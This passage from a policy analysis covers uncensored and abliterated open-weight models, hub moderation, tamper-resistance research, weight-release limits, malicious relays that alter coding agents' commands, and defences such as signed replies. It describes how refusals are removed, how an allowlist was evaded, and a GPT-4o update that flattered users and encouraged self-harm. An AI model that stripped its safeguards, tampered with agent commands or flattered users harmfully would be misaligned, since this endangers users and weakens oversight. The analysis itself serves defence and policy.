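Hugging Face already has rules that could cover some uncensored models. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* quotes a ban on content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems", but a model that never refuses wasn't necessarily designed for that. ConductAtlas also records a rule that users must reduce the risk of a model generating pro-terror material before they upload it, though this may apply only to Australian users. Almost any uncensored chatbot could write terrorist propaganda, so a strict reading would exclude most of them. Hugging Face evidently doesn't enforce the rule that way, since Stokel-Walker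 reports that more than 6,500 models tagged as uncensored, abliterated or similar were on the site in July.

Hugging Face doesn't always enforce its clearer rules either. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found dozens of models for making pornographic images of female celebrities, which the company's policy forbids. In October, the company removed the GLM-5.3 model with "offensive cyber" in its name, but the same uploader's version with a milder name stayed up. If the company mostly acts on names, uploaders will choose milder ones, and users will know less about what they are downloading.

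Warning labels involve a similar conflict. A label saying that a model has no safeguards would protect someone who wants a dependable assistant, but it would also help anyone searching for one without safeguards.

Because a few accounts make most of the copies, Hugging Face could close those accounts. Closing mradermacher's would remove 2,905 uncensored copies. Closing RichardErkhov's, the third largest, would remove 364, but it would also remove the rest of a collection of more than 26,000 models that has little to do with removing safeguards. Other people could also take over the work, since *Uncensored Open-weight Models* counted at least 1,011 accounts that repackage models. Changing the default models at Ollama might affect more users. Developers who use the Dolphin models only because Ollama offers them by default might accept safer ones.

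Models that hubs remove may reappear elsewhere. The image-model site Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models designed to imitate real people after changing its policy in May 2025. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* then found about 5,000 of them on Hugging Face, and others may have moved to sites the reporter didn't check. Weidmann told NPR that he is working to keep his abliteration tool, Heretic, available even if the hubs remove abliterated models.

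Nvidia, which agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, will take over these decisions. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026) promises to keep the site open to "every model builder" and says Nvidia can help improve its safety. Nvidia sells chips that people use to run models, so it has a reason to want more downloads. But a company its size has more to lose from a scandal than Hugging Face did on its own.

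Hubs could reduce p, the risk of infection, while burdening lawful users much less. They could run the scripts that come with new models on isolated Windows computers, which might have caught the fake Privacy Filter. They could also keep new accounts off the trending list for a few days, which would inconvenience honest newcomers only slightly.

### Safeguards that survive tampering

Developers want to release weights that stay safe after someone alters them. Some researchers try to train refusals that are harder to remove, and others try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model.

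The first approach isn't working yet. The University of Waterloo's finding about 21 open-weight models comes from *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which tested nine kinds of tampering on each model and searched for the most effective settings. It counted a result only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on a test of general ability. Even so, every model scored above 0.74 for harmfulness, on a scale from 0 to 1, under at least one kind of tampering. Five of the 21 were versions of Llama 3 to which researchers had added defenses against tampering.

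Developers of defenses against harmful retraining often report that a protected model resists thousands or tens of thousands of training steps. Hossain and colleagues cite outside tests in which the best defenses lasted only several hundred steps.

The second approach looks better for some subjects. Before training, a program searches the training text for material on a topic such as dangerous pathogens and removes it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites an experiment in which a model trained this way was over ten times as resistant to learning the material later as models given other protections after training. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), but it also discarded many harmless documents.

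Casper and colleagues describe another filtering attempt, on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, that was ineffective. They conclude that filtering out a whole scientific field gives more lasting protection than filtering out a niche topic or a general tendency such as toxicity. It is unclear whether filtering can work for hacking, because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers.

Filtering lowers s even after someone has removed a model's refusals, because a model that lacks the relevant knowledge isn't a working substitute. It also seems to work best on biological weapons, where H, the harm from each misuser, could be greatest. The drawback is that biologists may find the model less useful. Someone with enough data and skill could also train the model on what its developer left out.

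### Limits on releasing weights

A developer could instead keep its most capable weights private, or a government could require this. The usual argument is that nobody can undo the release of a model's weights. When outside testers found in April 2025 that an update to GPT-4o flattered users and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It can't recall copies of gpt-oss-120b, which people download from Hugging Face over 3 million times a month.

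Casper and colleagues suggest releasing models in stages, so that a developer can watch for misuse while it still controls access. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) argues that developers should be more cautious about a dangerous ability in an open-weight model than about the same ability in a hosted one. Z.ai helped write the framework, which is voluntary, and published it about two months after Anthropic's researchers got past the safeguards on Z.ai's GLM-5.3 with simple techniques. Z.ai's next release will be a good test of how seriously it takes the advice.

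Open weights also have large benefits. Tse and colleagues point out that outsiders can check a developer's claims, that some safety research requires the weights, and that people can adapt a model to a language its developer neglected. An organization can keep sensitive data on its own premises, as Hugging Face did after its break-in. Huang argues that open weights spread leadership in AI across more companies and institutions. In December 2026 the Business Software Alliance asked Congress to preserve access to open-weight models, citing lower costs across many industries (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

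Nvidia, Z.ai, software companies and the companies that sell access to closed models all have money at stake in this argument. Casper and colleagues, who mostly work at universities and research institutes, value open weights for research but also warn about their risks. The disagreement is largely about the few models near the frontier. Limiting those would raise C for researchers and businesses, and would lower s only if most capable developers observed the limit. A complete halt would still leave existing copies in use.

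The November House report focuses more on who makes open models than on whether they should exist. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) describes the two committees' investigation into how American companies came to use Chinese open-weight models. The committees compare these models to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later paid $5 billion to remove. The report also cites an attack in September and October, when someone broke into several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions, reportedly with a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

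The report makes 12 recommendations, including barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure and building an American open-weight alternative, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). These steps might reduce dependence on China, but they would do little about uncensored models. In the 10a Labs census, 57% of uncensored repositories came from Western models and 38% from Chinese ones. A better American open-weight model would give people who remove safeguards another good model to modify.

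Other American proposals also focus on business users. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill to promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reports that the administration is considering a disclosure rule for companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash. Neither proposal would stop anyone from downloading a model at home. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still help after a model's release, but only at the right chokepoints.

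### Protecting the buyers

Some measures would make relays and downloads less dangerous without trying to stop people from using them. Liu and colleagues, who tested relays for attacks on customers, want AI companies to start signing their models' replies. The customer's software would send a random number with each request. The company would return its reply with a digital signature covering the model's name, the random number, and any command for the customer's computer. The software would check the signature before running the command, and the check would fail if a relay had changed the command or reused an old reply. The signed model name should also expose a relay that supplied a cheaper model.

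As Crosley notes, signatures wouldn't keep prompts private. AI companies may also hesitate to build a feature that makes forbidden resellers more trustworthy, because safer relays could attract more customers and so increase D. But signatures would also protect people who use lawful intermediaries or run their own relay software.

Customers can already limit what a coding agent downloads and installs, without the companies' help. Liu and colleagues tested a rule that let an agent download only from approved websites and install only approved packages. The rule blocked every simple attack and wrongly stopped 1% of harmless commands. But an attacker who knew about it got past it every time, for instance by putting the malicious file on an approved site.

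*The Proxy Knows Too Much* proposes a relay called AEGIS that handles customers' text only inside an enclave, a part of a processor that the computer's owner can't read or alter. Before sending anything, the customer's software checks that the enclave is running the published code. In tests, AEGIS blocked attempts to alter commands and steal secrets, and added about six milliseconds to each request. But an operator who makes money by selling logs has no reason to install it. AEGIS would also reduce p but not T, because the operator still chooses which account to use and could bill a stranger for requests that AEGIS protects perfectly.

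Researchers could publish the names of relays that pass their tests, but this would advertise the honest relays as well as warn about the dishonest ones. It could also mislead customers, since two of the relays that passed the first test by Wu and colleagues failed it within weeks.

Model hubs could stop accepting new pickle files and require formats that hold only data. Developers would have to convert some ordinary models and update old software. The rule wouldn't stop malware in scripts that come with a model, as in the fake Privacy Filter.

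### Laws against sellers and specific uses

Legislators can ban a harmful product without restricting the models behind it. An EU ban on apps that make fake nude images of people took effect in December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). A narrow law like this targets harm directly and restricts lawful users very little.

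The law's weakness is that a skilled offender doesn't need an app. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. But many would-be customers can't or won't run a model themselves. An app that serves them usually needs advertising and payment processing, and the law gives the companies that provide these services a reason to refuse.

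Sellers of criminal AI services are harder to reach through the law because they are often anonymous and may live abroad. The defendants Microsoft named in the Storm-2139 case came from four countries. xAI could act against a service like Kriminal much faster than a court could. A new law also has little effect if nobody enforces it, as with the Chinese filing rules that most relays ignore.

Police would do best to start with the sellers whose products work, because swindlers don't help their customers commit crimes.
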